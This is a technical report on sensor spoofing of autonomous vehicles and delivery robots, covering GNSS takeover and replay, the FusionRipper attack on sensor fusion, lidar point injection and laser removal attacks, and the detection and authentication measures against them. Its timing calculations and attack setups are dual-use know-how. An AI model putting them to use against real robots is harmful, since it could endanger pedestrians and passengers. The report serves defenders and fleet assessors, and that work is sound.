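# Sensor Spoofing of Autonomous and Delivery Robots: Attacks, Detection, Safe Response and Incident Reporting

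## How robots sense their surroundings and what sensor spoofing is

Sensor spoofing is an attack in which someone sends a sensor a false physical signal that it processes as real. The signal might be a radio transmission that imitates a navigation satellite, or a laser pulse timed to look like a reflection from a nearby car. The attacker does not need to break into the robot's software, which runs as designed but on false inputs. The robot may then brake for a nonexistent obstacle, hit a real one, or travel to the wrong place.

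Sensor spoofing matters more as robots leave factories for public streets, where anyone standing nearby can reach their sensors with light, sound or radio waves. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week in *Advice, not control* (2026). Starship, whose small wheeled robots carry meals and groceries along sidewalks, reports about 150,000 road and driveway crossings a day in *Who we are*.

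### One delivery, from sensor to motor

A sidewalk robot delivering a meal needs localisation, an estimate of its own position and heading. One input is GNSS (satellite positioning systems such as GPS). A GNSS receiver calculates its position from the signals of several satellites, but the result can be imprecise among buildings. Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous robot successfully delivers takeout for the first time* put the accuracy of an early Starship robot's GPS at around 30 metres, which is wider than many streets. The robot therefore compared its camera view with a 3D map it had already built of the neighbourhood. Between these position fixes, wheel encoders count the turns of the wheels and inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) measure the robot's motion. Small errors in these measurements add up until the next fix corrects them.

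The robot also needs perception, the software that turns sensor data into a list of surrounding objects. Cameras supply colour and fine detail, so the robot can tell a red light from a green one. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. One lidar scan produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Ultrasonic sensors use sound to measure distance at short range.

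Prediction software then estimates where the pedestrians and cars will go, planning software chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into motor commands. The robot moves, its sensors take new readings, and the cycle starts again.

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey), Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) describe this loop with three quantities at each moment *t*: the sensor readings *z*, the estimated state *x* and the control outputs *u*. One part of the state describes the robot's own position and speed, and the other describes its environment. The attacker can change only *z*, and the errors in *x* and *u* follow. The effect depends heavily on which part of *x* is wrong. A slowly shifting false position can lead a vehicle to the wrong destination over several minutes, whereas a false obstacle can make it brake hard at once.

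Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK*, a later survey, that cars, ground robots and drones share this chain of modules. Both surveys leave out designs in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, so their findings apply to such designs only by analogy.

### Four platforms compared

Waymo (2024) announced a robotaxi sensor set of 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, plus outside microphones that pick up sirens. Waymo says the car matches live sensor data against the company's own detailed maps, so it does not depend on GPS alone for its position, and that it has two inertial systems that check each other.

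Sidewalk robots vary more in their sensors. Starship lists twelve cameras, radar and time-of-flight sensors, which, like lidar, measure distance with light. Its robots also carry ultrasonic sensors. *Что внутри робота* ("What is inside the robot"), a slide deck by Golomedov, the technical head of a Russian robot programme, presents lidar as the main sensor for both detecting objects and localisation. The attacks that apply therefore depend on the particular robot, so anyone assessing a fleet has to start from its actual list of sensors.

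Alshammari, Luo and Chen (2024) give the broadest picture of indoor robots in *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems*. They searched the websites of 14 leading companies between April and June 2023, found 40 commercial models for places such as hospitals and restaurants, and derived a common architecture from datasheets, manuals and videos. Every model had navigation, obstacle avoidance and an emergency button. According to the study's conference poster, 37.5% of models worked with elevators, 30% used the vendor's cloud service, 22.5% had a mobile app and 12.5% used ceiling markers. These percentages count only what public documents mention, so the true shares may well be higher. The study identifies navigation systems, sensors and cameras as physical entry points for an attacker but includes no spoofing experiment.

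Delivery drones depend most on inertial sensors, because a drone has to correct its balance continuously. According to Zhang and colleagues, the innermost control loop of PX4, a widely used flight controller, runs 400 times a second. Some drones also use a downward-facing camera to measure drift.

| Platform | Main sensors | Speed | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Cameras, lidar, radar, inertial sensors, detailed maps | Up to freeway speed | Remote staff, mostly at the vehicle's request |
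| Sidewalk robot | Cameras, radar, ultrasound, GNSS; lidar on some models | About 4 mph for Starship | Remote staff who monitor and can step in |
| Indoor delivery robot | Onboard mapping and inertial sensors, no GNSS; ceiling markers on some models | Usually slower than outdoor robots | Emergency button, people in the building |
| Delivery drone | Inertial sensors, GNSS, downward camera on some models | Cannot simply stop in place and switch off | Too slow for the balancing loop |

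The slower a robot moves, the more time a human has to respond to a false reading. A sidewalk robot at 4 mph takes almost a minute to cover 100 metres, and it can stop and wait for advice. A car at 70 mph covers the same distance in just over three seconds and "doesn't have the same luxury", according to ASME's *Using Robots to Deliver the Goods*, an engineering article on Starship.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for its 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. They respond to requests from the cars' software rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and the software can reject their guidance. This works when the software detects its own uncertainty, but a successful spoof may cause it to make an error with high confidence and send no request. Waymo also reports a median one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad.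 A car at 70 mph travels nearly eight metres in 250 milliseconds.

How often robotaxis need such help is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven American companies, found that all seven refused to disclose the figure. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. The report also cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, which shows that remote assistants can introduce errors as well as catch them.

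People monitor sidewalk robots more closely, at least according to the robots' makers. Starship says a remote assistant constantly monitors its robots, and Machi reported in *Debrief* that people remotely controlled the robots of Coco, a competitor, until early 2026.

### What spoofing is not

Jamming drowns a sensor's signal in noise, making its output useless. Xu and colleagues exclude it from their survey because it gives the attacker little control over what the robot does and is usually easy to notice. In practice, jamming and spoofing can overlap. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that jam a radar by saturating it, so that one real object disappears from an otherwise plausible scene.

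An altered object is a real thing, such as a sticker, mirror or projected image, designed to make perception software err. Xu and colleagues count stickers and specially shaped objects as spoofing too. A narrower definition that excludes altered objects is more practical for defenders, because a camera that photographs a doctored stop sign has recorded it accurately. Testing the camera will find nothing wrong, so the fix has to be in the software that interprets the image or in a comparison with other information.

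Ordinary faults can look like attacks. In March 2026, two delivery robots in Chicago crashed into glass bus shelters within two days of each other. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) includes both companies' explanations. The chief executive of Serve Robotics said that three sensors on its robot had failed at the same moment and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's video. Coco said that dull light had hidden the glass from its robot's sensors and that a remote operator had chosen to steer through the shelter. Nobody had sent either robot a false signal. But an investigator might also expect a capable attacker to make three sensors fail at once, so that symptom alone is weak evidence of the cause.

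Hacking changes the robot's software or its network messages. Alshammari and colleagues found that they could take apart the Android app that runs on one commercial indoor robot, modify its code and alter its interface, because nothing in the app detected tampering. The app's backup settings could also expose indoor maps and delivery schedules. Code signing and stricter storage settings are familiar remedies for flaws like these. Researchers often don't show that a hack leads to physical harm. In *CPExploiter*, Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues found that 76.3% of studies of network attacks on drones stopped at finding and confirming the software weakness.

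### Why encryption does not keep out a false signal

Encryption hides a message from anyone who lacks the key, a digital signature shows who sent it, and access control decides who may log in. These measures protect data, but spoofing happens earlier, by interfering with the signals that reach a robot's sensors before the sensors turn them into data.

When a false laser pulse strikes a lidar's detector, the detector produces an electrical signal, as it would for a true reflection, and the lidar converts the signal into a point at a certain distance. An encrypted cable connection then delivers that point to the main computer, intact and correctly signed. The signature proves only that the lidar sent the measurement, not that the light reflected off a real object.

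Any remedy has to mark the physical signal itself. Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness of GPS to its lack of signal authentication, which a satellite system could in principle add. Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors measure energy that they emit themselves, so they can vary it in ways that an outsider cannot easily predict. Zhang and colleagues report that newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable pattern, and that researchers have already attacked some of these designs. Cameras and inertial sensors do not have this option, because a camera takes in whatever light arrives and an inertial sensor responds to any force that moves its internal parts, including the force of sound.

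### The attacker's position and knowledge

An attacker at the roadside has to wait for the robot and has only a short time to attack it as it passes. That may be enough to cause one sudden stop, but many attacks need longer because tracking software discards an object that appears in only one frame. An attacker in a following vehicle can keep the false signal going. An attacker on board, for instance as a passenger or through a hidden device, travels with the robot and avoids most of the difficulty of aiming. Stickers and planted objects need nobody present once they are in place.

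Of the sensor types that Xu and colleagues review, only attacks on ultrasonic sensors require the attacker's equipment to be within five metres. They class sound attacks on inertial sensors as longer-range. In a later survey, Zhang and colleagues write that these sound attacks need close proximity and precise alignment, and that background noise, mounting and shielding easily disrupt them. Their more cautious view seems the better guide for a robot moving along a street.

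An attacker's knowledge of the target matters as much as their position. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the robot's algorithms and settings, while in a black-box attack they know only its outward behaviour. Many published attacks assume white-box knowledge, and some assume more than an outsider could plausibly have. Zhang and colleagues point to a satellite-spoofing method that relies on the victim's own lidar image. Detailed knowledge is a reasonable assumption for indoor robots, though, because an attacker can buy or rent the same model and study it, as Alshammari and colleagues point out. A robotaxi is harder to obtain, but an attacker may still be able to get the same sensors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid robots, notes that attacks that bias one type of sensor apply to any robot that carries that type.

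### Laboratory results and real incidents

Nearly all the evidence on spoofing of ground robots comes from researchers. Zhang and colleagues selected 121 papers for detailed study. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their catalogue, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Commercial robotaxis rely on fusion, so most of these attacks show that a component can fail, but not whether the whole vehicle would. Xu and colleagues list 103 possible routes of attack, but earlier work had demonstrated only 26 of them. They derived the other 77 from their model of how robots function, and tested their new methods on recorded driving data and in simulation.

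There seem to be no documented cases in English or Russian, up to December 2026, of anyone spoofing the sensors of a commercial delivery robot in service. It is less certain whether this is also true of robotaxis, because the surveys collect research papers and do not search incident records. Recorded hostility towards sidewalk robots has been cruder. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a passer-by in Philadelphia kicked over an Uber Eats robot. The lack of reported spoofing is weak evidence of safety, because an operator could easily record a brief, successful attack as a sensor fault.

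Criminals and armies already spoof satellite positioning. RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) relays a report of its use against road freight in the United States. In Russia, military jamming and spoofing meant for drones have disrupted drivers' navigation, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Updates Maps to Reduce Navigation Errors Amid GPS Disruptions* (2025). A delivery robot using GNSS in such an area would receive the same false signals even if nobody was targeting it.

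## False satellite positions and how receivers resist them

### From travel times to a position

A navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time it sends its signal. A GNSS receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, to get its distance from the satellite. A one-microsecond error in the travel time therefore changes the measured distance by about 300 metres.

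The receiver's own clock is too cheap to keep time this precisely, so the receiver treats its clock error as one more unknown. Leaving aside smaller errors, such as delays in the atmosphere, the measured distance *ρ* to a satellite is

*ρ* = *d* + *c* × *b*

where *d* is the true distance, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the receiver's clock error. Three coordinates and one clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Receivers on built-up streets often lack a clear view of that many, according to KENOTOM's *NAVISP-EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT* (2026), a Greek engineering company's study for the European Space Agency (ESA).

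If a spoofer delays every signal by one microsecond, the whole delay ends up in the clock term *b*, so the receiver's clock is wrong but its position is still right. To move the position, the attacker has to shift the arrival times by different amounts that all fit one false place. If that place is 30 metres east of the true one, a satellite low in the eastern sky would be 30 metres closer, so its signal has to arrive about 100 nanoseconds early. The signal from a satellite low in the west has to arrive about 100 nanoseconds late, and the timing of a signal from directly overhead hardly changes.

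An attacker can produce even the early signal because ordinary civil signals are predictable. Each satellite repeats a published code, and the receiver finds the signal by sliding its own copy of the code along the incoming noise until it lines up with the satellite's. Anyone who can build a receiver from the published description can also generate the code, and the standard civil GPS signal has no digital signature to show who sent it.

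The real signals are also very weak. The satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres (Cockfield, 2026, *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale*), and their signals reach the ground at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts, below the receiver's own electrical noise. A small transmitter nearby can easily produce a stronger signal.

### Abrupt and gradual takeover

In an abrupt takeover, the attacker transmits much stronger signals without matching their timing to the real ones. The receiver loses track of the satellites, searches again and locks onto the false signals. The position and time it reports usually jump. Software can catch this by rejecting any movement the robot could not make, such as 500 metres in one second.

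A receiver leaving a tunnel is an easier target because it has lost the satellites and is searching for them, so an attacker near the exit has no existing lock to break. Some jump in position is also normal at that point. KENOTOM lists tunnel exits among the unsolved problems of automated driving, since the vehicle has to regain a satellite position without accepting a false or unstable one.

In a gradual takeover, the false signals first arrive aligned in time with the real ones. The attacker raises the power of the false signals until the receiver follows them, and only then begins to shift their timing. The receiver never loses its lock, and the position never jumps. Throughout the attack, the attacker has to keep an up-to-date estimate of where the target's antenna is and how it is moving.

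If a false position drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, slower than walking pace, the error after one second is 50 centimetres. That is normal in a city, where reflections from buildings can cause errors of several metres. The error grows to 5 metres after ten seconds, more than the width of a traffic lane, and to 30 metres after a minute, when the robot's estimated position may be on the next street. The signals' arrival times change by less than two nanoseconds each second, and no single step looks suspicious.

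If spoofing makes a robot's position appear to drift right, its controller steers left to compensate, and the robot ends up to the left of its path. The same false drift looks like a heading error of only 1.4 degrees for a car at 45 mph but about 16 degrees for a sidewalk robot at 4 mph, and wheel and inertial data can contradict the larger error much more easily.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, led by Todd Humphreys, demonstrated gradual takeover on real vehicles. In June 2012, at the White Sands test range in New Mexico, they took over the GPS receiver of a small hovering helicopter drone from more than half a kilometre away. The false signals made the drone appear to rise, so its autopilot descended, and a safety pilot had to take control before it hit the ground. A year later the team spoofed the receivers of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. No alarm sounded,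 but the chart showed the ship drifting off course, and when the crew corrected the apparent drift, they steered the ship off its true course.

Both owners had agreed to the tests, and in the yacht test the transmitter was on board. Cockfield calls stealing GPS-guided drones by spoofing "fairly trivial", which seems too strong for something that took an expert team and a military test range. The equipment has become cheaper since then, however. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites a basic spoofer that cost $223, and more capable ones, able to imitate ten or more satellites at once, for about the price of a laptop.

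### FusionRipper and vehicles that combine sensors

The drone and the yacht relied heavily on GPS. A robotaxi combines GPS with lidar and inertial measurements, and many researchers expected the combination to defeat spoofing in practice. Shen and colleagues tested this on the localisation software in Apollo, a self-driving system made by the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu was already using Apollo in a taxi service, and the software's published average error was only 5.4 centimetres.

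Apollo uses a Kalman filter, a method that keeps a running estimate of position along with a measure of its uncertainty. Inertial sensors move the estimate forward 200 times a second. A lidar position, found by matching laser scans to a map, corrects it five times a second, and GPS corrects it once a second. In one dimension, each correction is

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (measurement − old estimate), where *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

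*P* is the variance (the squared uncertainty) of the filter's estimate and *R* is the variance of the measurement. If the two are equal, *K* is one half and the estimate moves halfway towards the measurement. If *P* is much smaller than *R*, the estimate barely moves.

The residual is the difference between the measurement and the old estimate. Before each correction, the filter squares the residual and divides it by *P* + *R*. If the result exceeds a threshold, usually 3.841, the filter treats the measurement as an outlier and discards it or uses only part of it. A result of 3.841 corresponds to a residual of about two standard deviations.

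The researchers first searched for the sequence of false GPS positions that would shift the estimate furthest in ten seconds, using a four-minute recording of a drive in Sunnyvale, California. In 76% of the ten-second windows, fusion kept even the best sequence from shifting the estimate by 0.895 metres, the smallest shift that would take a car off a local road. The outlier test limited the effect of the first false position to a few centimetres, and five lidar corrections followed before the next false position. On a simulated drive without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate by more than 7.6 centimetres.

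In 14% of the windows, however, the error passed two metres and grew exponentially. These were mostly periods when both the filter's position estimate and the lidar matching were uncertain. *K* was then large for GPS, so each false position moved the estimate a long way. The correct lidar positions were soon so far from the estimate that the outlier test rejected them, and the estimate then followed GPS alone. The researchers call this the take-over effect.

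FusionRipper, the attack they built on this finding, has two stages. The attacker first follows the victim's car and probes for one of these uncertain periods, then increases the false offset exponentially. The researchers tested it on six recordings of real drives, from Apollo and a Korean urban dataset, and allowed two minutes per attack.

| Goal on a local road | Shift needed | Success, best settings for each recording | Average success, settings found beforehand |
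|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the road | 0.895 m | At least 97% | 84.2% |
| Enter the opposite lane | 2.405 m | At least 91.3% | 80.7% |

With the best settings, successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. Those figures assume the attacker has already found the right settings for each drive, so the last column better reflects a real attack. Finding settings beforehand took up to half a day.

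The researchers altered the GPS data fed to the software, without transmitting a false signal or driving a car off a road. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the receiver and that the car relied on localisation alone to stay in its lane, as they said advanced systems did at the time. A car that also checks the lane markings with its cameras could detect the contradiction. Robotaxi companies do not publish how much weight their current software gives to GNSS, so the results are weak evidence about whether a 2026 robotaxi would leave the road. They do show that a buyer whose supplier says "we use sensor fusion" still needs to know what happens when the lidar match is poor and GNSS looks like the most certain sensor.

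### Spoofing by thieves and armies

The clearest recent criminal use of GPS spoofing is cargo theft. Thieves in the United States have been targeting shipments of AI data centre equipment. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, cites expert estimates of more than $100 million in stolen components since June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the losses in the hundreds of millions and lists GPS spoofing among the thieves' methods, along with hacked accounts. Heavy Duty Trucking, an American trade magazine, calls GPS spoofing a common tactic for hiding unauthorised route changes.

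In such a theft, the thief deceives the tracking device, and the truck's driver may know exactly where the truck is. This is much easier than misdirecting a moving robot, because a thief who already has the trailer can put a transmitter right beside the tracker, and the false route only has to look plausible to a dispatcher. In an early American test with two trucks, researchers fooled a receiver from about nine metres away. Anyone who steals a delivery robot could use the same method to stop its owner from finding it.

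None of these reports gives the number of thefts that involved a false radio signal, so the value of the stolen goods does not measure how common GPS spoofing is. Thieves also steal logins to tracking portals, so some may change the location record instead of sending a false signal. The word "spoofing" can add to the confusion because it does not always refer to GPS. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) warns of "spoofed emails", which have a forged sender and which criminals use to get into freight companies' computers.

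Armies spoof on a far larger scale. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026) relays a New York Times report on Lima, a Ukrainian system that jams and spoofs satellite signals to divert Russian drones and missiles. As a company spokesman led the reporters to its antennas, his car's navigation system placed it in the Peruvian capital, 7,628 miles away, and he had to pull over. RNTF, an American foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, says Ukrainian forces do not run the interference around the clock because civilians need the signals too. It also cautions that wartime reports on this subject can contain errors or deliberate misinformation.

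If spoofing makes a delivery robot in Kyiv appear to jump to Peru, its software can easily reject the false position. But that does not recover the true position, so the robot would have to continue on its other sensors or stop.

Surveys from space suggest that interference is widespread. Xona, an American company, operates a test satellite in low orbit that can receive GPS signals as well as send its own. Cockfield links to a Space.com report on the satellite's measurements, with a headline that calls the scale of signal tampering immense. An earlier investigation, cited by Shen and colleagues, counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian ships' systems in Russia from 2016 onwards. Operators can use such surveys to identify regions that call for caution, but they are little help in judging the risk of a targeted attack, because a satellite is unlikely to detect a weak transmitter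 aimed at one robot on one street.

### Checks on signal strength, direction and agreement

A receiver can look for signs of spoofing in the signals themselves, most simply by checking their strength. Real satellite signals arrive within a narrow range of power, so a sudden rise in the strength of all of them, or in the total power at the antenna, is suspicious. This check catches an overpowering transmitter but can miss an attacker who keeps the false signals only slightly stronger than the real ones. It is also hard to tune for a city, where signals fade behind buildings and recover at the next crossing. A threshold strict enough to catch the careful attacker can also mistake these recoveries for spoofing.

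The direction of a signal is harder to fake, because real satellites are spread across the sky and a single spoofer sends all its imitation signals from one place. A receiver with two antennas can detect this by comparing when each signal reaches each antenna. The main civil GPS signal has a wavelength of 19 centimetres. If the antennas are 9.5 centimetres apart, a signal from directly overhead reaches both at the same moment, while one arriving along the line between them reaches the second antenna half a wavelength later. The delay therefore varies among real satellites but is the same for every signal from a single spoofer.

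An attacker with several transmitters in different places can imitate some of that variety. Reflections also make real signals arrive from the wrong direction, which is again worst between tall buildings. Extra antennas add cost, and a small robot has little room for them. KENOTOM rates a version with a rotating antenna at 4 to 5 on the nine-step technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in operation. An antenna array can also reduce its sensitivity in the spoofer's direction, which may let the robot keep using the real satellites, whereas most other checks can only raise an alarm.

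A receiver can also compare the positions it gets from different satellite systems. The four global systems are GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou, and most automated-driving systems can use several of them, according to *ESA NAVISP EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT* (Säger, Mänz and Halft, 2026), a second study for ESA. If an attacker imitates only GPS, the GPS position will drift away from the others. But an attacker can imitate two or more systems consistently, or jam the rest so that the receiver has nothing to compare. This check therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, and it works only if the software treats the loss of three systems at once as a warning sign.

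*Survey of Detection Techniques for GPS Spoofing in Connected Vehicles* (He, 2025) reviewed 78 studies from 2015 to 2024 and found that they generally lacked shared benchmarks and testing on real roads. One detector it describes reached 99% accuracy, but only in a driving simulator. Another, GPS-IDS, had an F1 score (which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms) of 97.1% in simulation and 94.4% on real data from one vehicle in controlled scenarios. A fleet operator should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on its own streets before relying on any published success rate.

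### Signed signals and the replay problem

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), operational since July 2025, lets receivers check whether a satellite's message came from Galileo. Each satellite sends its usual data on orbit and time together with a short tag, which Galileo calculates from the data with a secret key. The receiver stores the data and the tag until Galileo publishes the key a little later, then repeats the calculation to see whether the tag matches.

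The receiver rejects any tag that arrives after its key has become public, so a forger can't use a published key to make tags the receiver will accept. To tell whether a tag is late, the receiver needs to know the time to within tens of seconds from a source other than the satellites it is checking. The keys form a chain, so the receiver can check each new key against an older one and trace the chain back to a digital signature.

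OSNMA stops an attacker from forging Galileo messages but does not protect other satellite systems. However, Säger and colleagues describe a commercial service from Trimble that adds message authentication to its correction data. OSNMA also does not help a robot if its software still accepts unsigned GPS signals whenever the Galileo check fails. KENOTOM places the use of OSNMA checks in road vehicles at readiness level 5 to 6, so their use in vehicles is less mature than the satellite service itself.

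The American counterpart, Chimera, goes further by protecting the code that receivers use for timing. It hides small markers in the code at places that nobody can predict without a key, so an attacker who generates the code from the public description will not know where to put them. The receiver records the signal, obtains the key afterwards and checks that the markers are there. The US Air Force Research Laboratory planned to test Chimera on NTS-3, an experimental satellite launched in August 2025. There seems to be no routine Chimera service yet, so a robot that uses ordinary civil GPS has no markers to check.

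Neither method stops an attacker who replays genuine signals. They could use an antenna in a car park to receive signals from all the satellites overhead and retransmit them to a robot 500 metres away. Every message, tag and marker is genuine, so all the authentication checks succeed. The extra journey adds at least 1.7 microseconds, but it adds the same amount to every satellite's signal. The receiver therefore treats the delay as part of its clock error *b* and calculates the antenna's position instead of its own.

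A more capable attacker could separate the satellites' signals and delay each by a different amount to move the calculated position elsewhere. The position depends on when each signal arrives, but authentication shows only who composed the signal, and a delay leaves the message unchanged. This is why CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes Galileo's authentication as resistance to "certain spoofing attacks".

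Replayed signals always arrive late, so a receiver with a steady enough clock would detect a jump in *b* when the replay begins. Small delays are hard to detect with a cheap clock, and a receiver that has just restarted has no earlier value of *b* to compare against. Direction checks help here too, because the replayed signals all come from one transmitter.

### Stronger signals from low orbit

Satellites in low orbit are much closer to the ground, so their signals arrive stronger. According to Cockfield, Xona's signals are about 100 times stronger than standard GNSS signals. A jammer would need 100 times the power to drown them out as effectively, or would have to be ten times closer, because signal strength falls with the square of distance. It would therefore be much harder to disrupt a whole district from one rooftop.

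Low-orbit signals would give less protection against a transmitter hidden on the robot itself, where even a small device can produce a stronger signal than any satellite, so they still need authentication. KENOTOM considers them useful as a cross-check against spoofing only if they are authenticated, and puts new commercial low-orbit systems at readiness level 4. Operators can plan for these signals but can't rely on them yet. The satellites also cross the sky quickly, so a receiver has to switch between them often and cope with large shifts in frequency. VDA, the German car industry's association, supports a European low-orbit system because it considers existing satellite services not available or reliable enough for safety-critical driving, especially in cities.

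### Gaps that the ESA studies found

ESA commissioned the two 2026 studies in parallel to find out what positioning for automated vehicles still lacks. Säger and colleagues, of the German consultancy acitoflux, started from 49 uses, including robotaxis and last-mile delivery robots. They scored the 24 that were not yet fully mature, rating each on ten qualities. A score below 0.5 meant a negligible gap, and one above 2.5 meant the gap blocked the use.

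Across all ten qualities, the consultants found the main gaps in availability, robustness (which includes resistance to jamming and spoofing) and verification (the ability to prove that a system works), rather than in accuracy. The average gap was 1.57 for technical performance and 1.86 for the group covering cost, scale and verification. These scores are the consultants' judgements, based on interviews and literature, so their order is more informative than their exact values.

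KENOTOM, working with the National Technical University of Athens, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It listed 38 constraints on positioning for automated vehicles and classed six as cybersecurity threats. It rated established rules and standards for managing vehicle cybersecurity at readiness level 8, but direction-based spoofing detection at only 4 to 5 and lightweight machine-learning detection at 4. A manufacturer could therefore have a mature security process and still lack a detector proven on the road.

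Cities combine several of these weaknesses. Tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals, which makes it harder to distinguish a false position from an inaccurate one, and a robot's fusion software may also be less certain there. In trials that KENOTOM cites, using lidar to help identify reflected signals raised the share of driving time with a high-precision satellite fix from about 14% to 30%.

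A project led by the University of Warwick identified around 90 attributes that matter when assessing a vehicle's positioning, including cyber resilience and the choice of antenna, according to ESA's *Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL3-033 "A Confidence Validation Network for PNT"* (2026). With so many variables, a successful test on one vehicle in one city is limited evidence for a different vehicle or city.

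Fleets could supply some of the missing evidence. Their receivers already measure signal strength, visible satellites and residuals, but operators usually process these data only within each vehicle. Säger and colleagues propose pooling the data across fleets to map where satellite positioning regularly fails or suffers interference, and report that no such system is established for road vehicles. An operator could start with its own logs. If a robot loses its satellite position at the same corner every day, buildings are probably the cause, but a first loss on a familiar route is worth investigating.

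## False lidar readings and how the sensor can reject them

Unlike a GNSS receiver, a lidar can check whether an echo matches the pulse it sent, which gives designers more ways to reject false signals.

### From an echo to a point

A lidar calculates the distance to a surface as

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between the laser pulse and its echo. An echo from a car 45 metres away arrives after 300 nanoseconds. If the lidar accepts a false pulse after 200 nanoseconds instead, the car appears at 30 metres. A pulse accepted 100 nanoseconds too early therefore places the surface 15 metres too near.

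A lidar works out each point's direction from the angle at which it fired the laser. An attacker sets a false point's distance by timing the pulse, and its direction by choosing when in the scan to send it. A strong beam registers even when the lidar points well to one side of the attacker. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers altered nearly all the points across about 80 degrees, enough to cover most of the road ahead.

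False pulses are also stronger than real echoes, because the attacker's beam travels straight into the detector, while a real echo is only the small part of the laser light that a surface scatters back. Many lidars keep only the strongest peak after each pulse they emit, so they record the false pulse instead of the real echo.

### Adding an object that is not there

The simplest injection attack records a lidar's pulse and sends it back after a delay. It can only create false objects farther away than the attacker, because the pulse has to reach the attacker before the copy can leave. To make an obstacle appear nearer, the attacker must predict when the lidar will fire. Suppose the attacker stands 50 metres away and wants an obstacle to appear at 10 metres. The false pulse has to arrive 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires but takes 167 nanoseconds to get there, so the attacker must send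 it 100 nanoseconds before the lidar fires.

Attackers can inject false points into the readings of older lidars, which fire in a fixed, repeating pattern. The attacker has to know the pattern for that model and detect where the lidar is in its scan. In 2020, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reported at most 200 stable false points on a small Velodyne lidar. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2023 a team had reached 4,200 points with an attack called PLA-LiDAR, and that two common object detectors detected nonexistent objects in 51% to 98% of cases.

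Newer lidars shift the time of each firing by a small random amount. With shifts of up to 100 nanoseconds, the points of a false flat wall scatter over 15 metres of depth. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues conclude in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025) that this timing randomisation defeats injection attacks that depend on a predictable scan. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, also lists it among the features that make it hard to inject a chosen shape. Fleets with older lidars lack this protection, so an operator should ask which exact model a robot uses and whether its firing times are random.

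### Erasing an object that is there

In a high-frequency removal attack, the attacker hides an object by flooding the lidar's receiver with rapid laser pulses, without having to predict when the lidar will fire. Each time it fires, one of these pulses arrives at an arbitrary moment and is stronger than the real echo. The points that belonged to a pedestrian end up at random distances, and the detection software no longer finds a person. This is a form of jamming, but it affects only part of the scan, so the rest of the scene can look normal.

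The attacker needs a laser that matches the lidar's wavelength, which is the same for most lidars, and has to keep it aimed at a small moving target. Aiming has long been the main practical obstacle. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malicious software inside lidars, still cites the need for precise aiming and continuous interaction as reasons laser spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles. Before 2025, no published test had attacked a lidar on a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h or from more than 15 metres away, apart from the same team's preliminary work.

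Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that finds the lidar by the infrared light it emits and turns to follow it. At 100 metres, an aim that is off by one degree misses by 1.7 metres. The device aimed at a car 110 metres away as the car drove towards it at up to 60 km/h. It cost about $2,300, plus about $11,400 for laboratory equipment and a laptop.

A pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres from the device. When the car was travelling at 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away. Braking from that speed takes roughly 20 metres, and a reaction time of half a second adds another eight, so a car that first detected a person in its lane at 20 metres would not stop in time.

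The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers used a straight, flat private road and set the device at the lidar's known height, so it only had to turn horizontally. They made four runs at each speed. A human drove the car, so the tests measured what the detection software missed, but no self-driving system had to react at 60 km/h.

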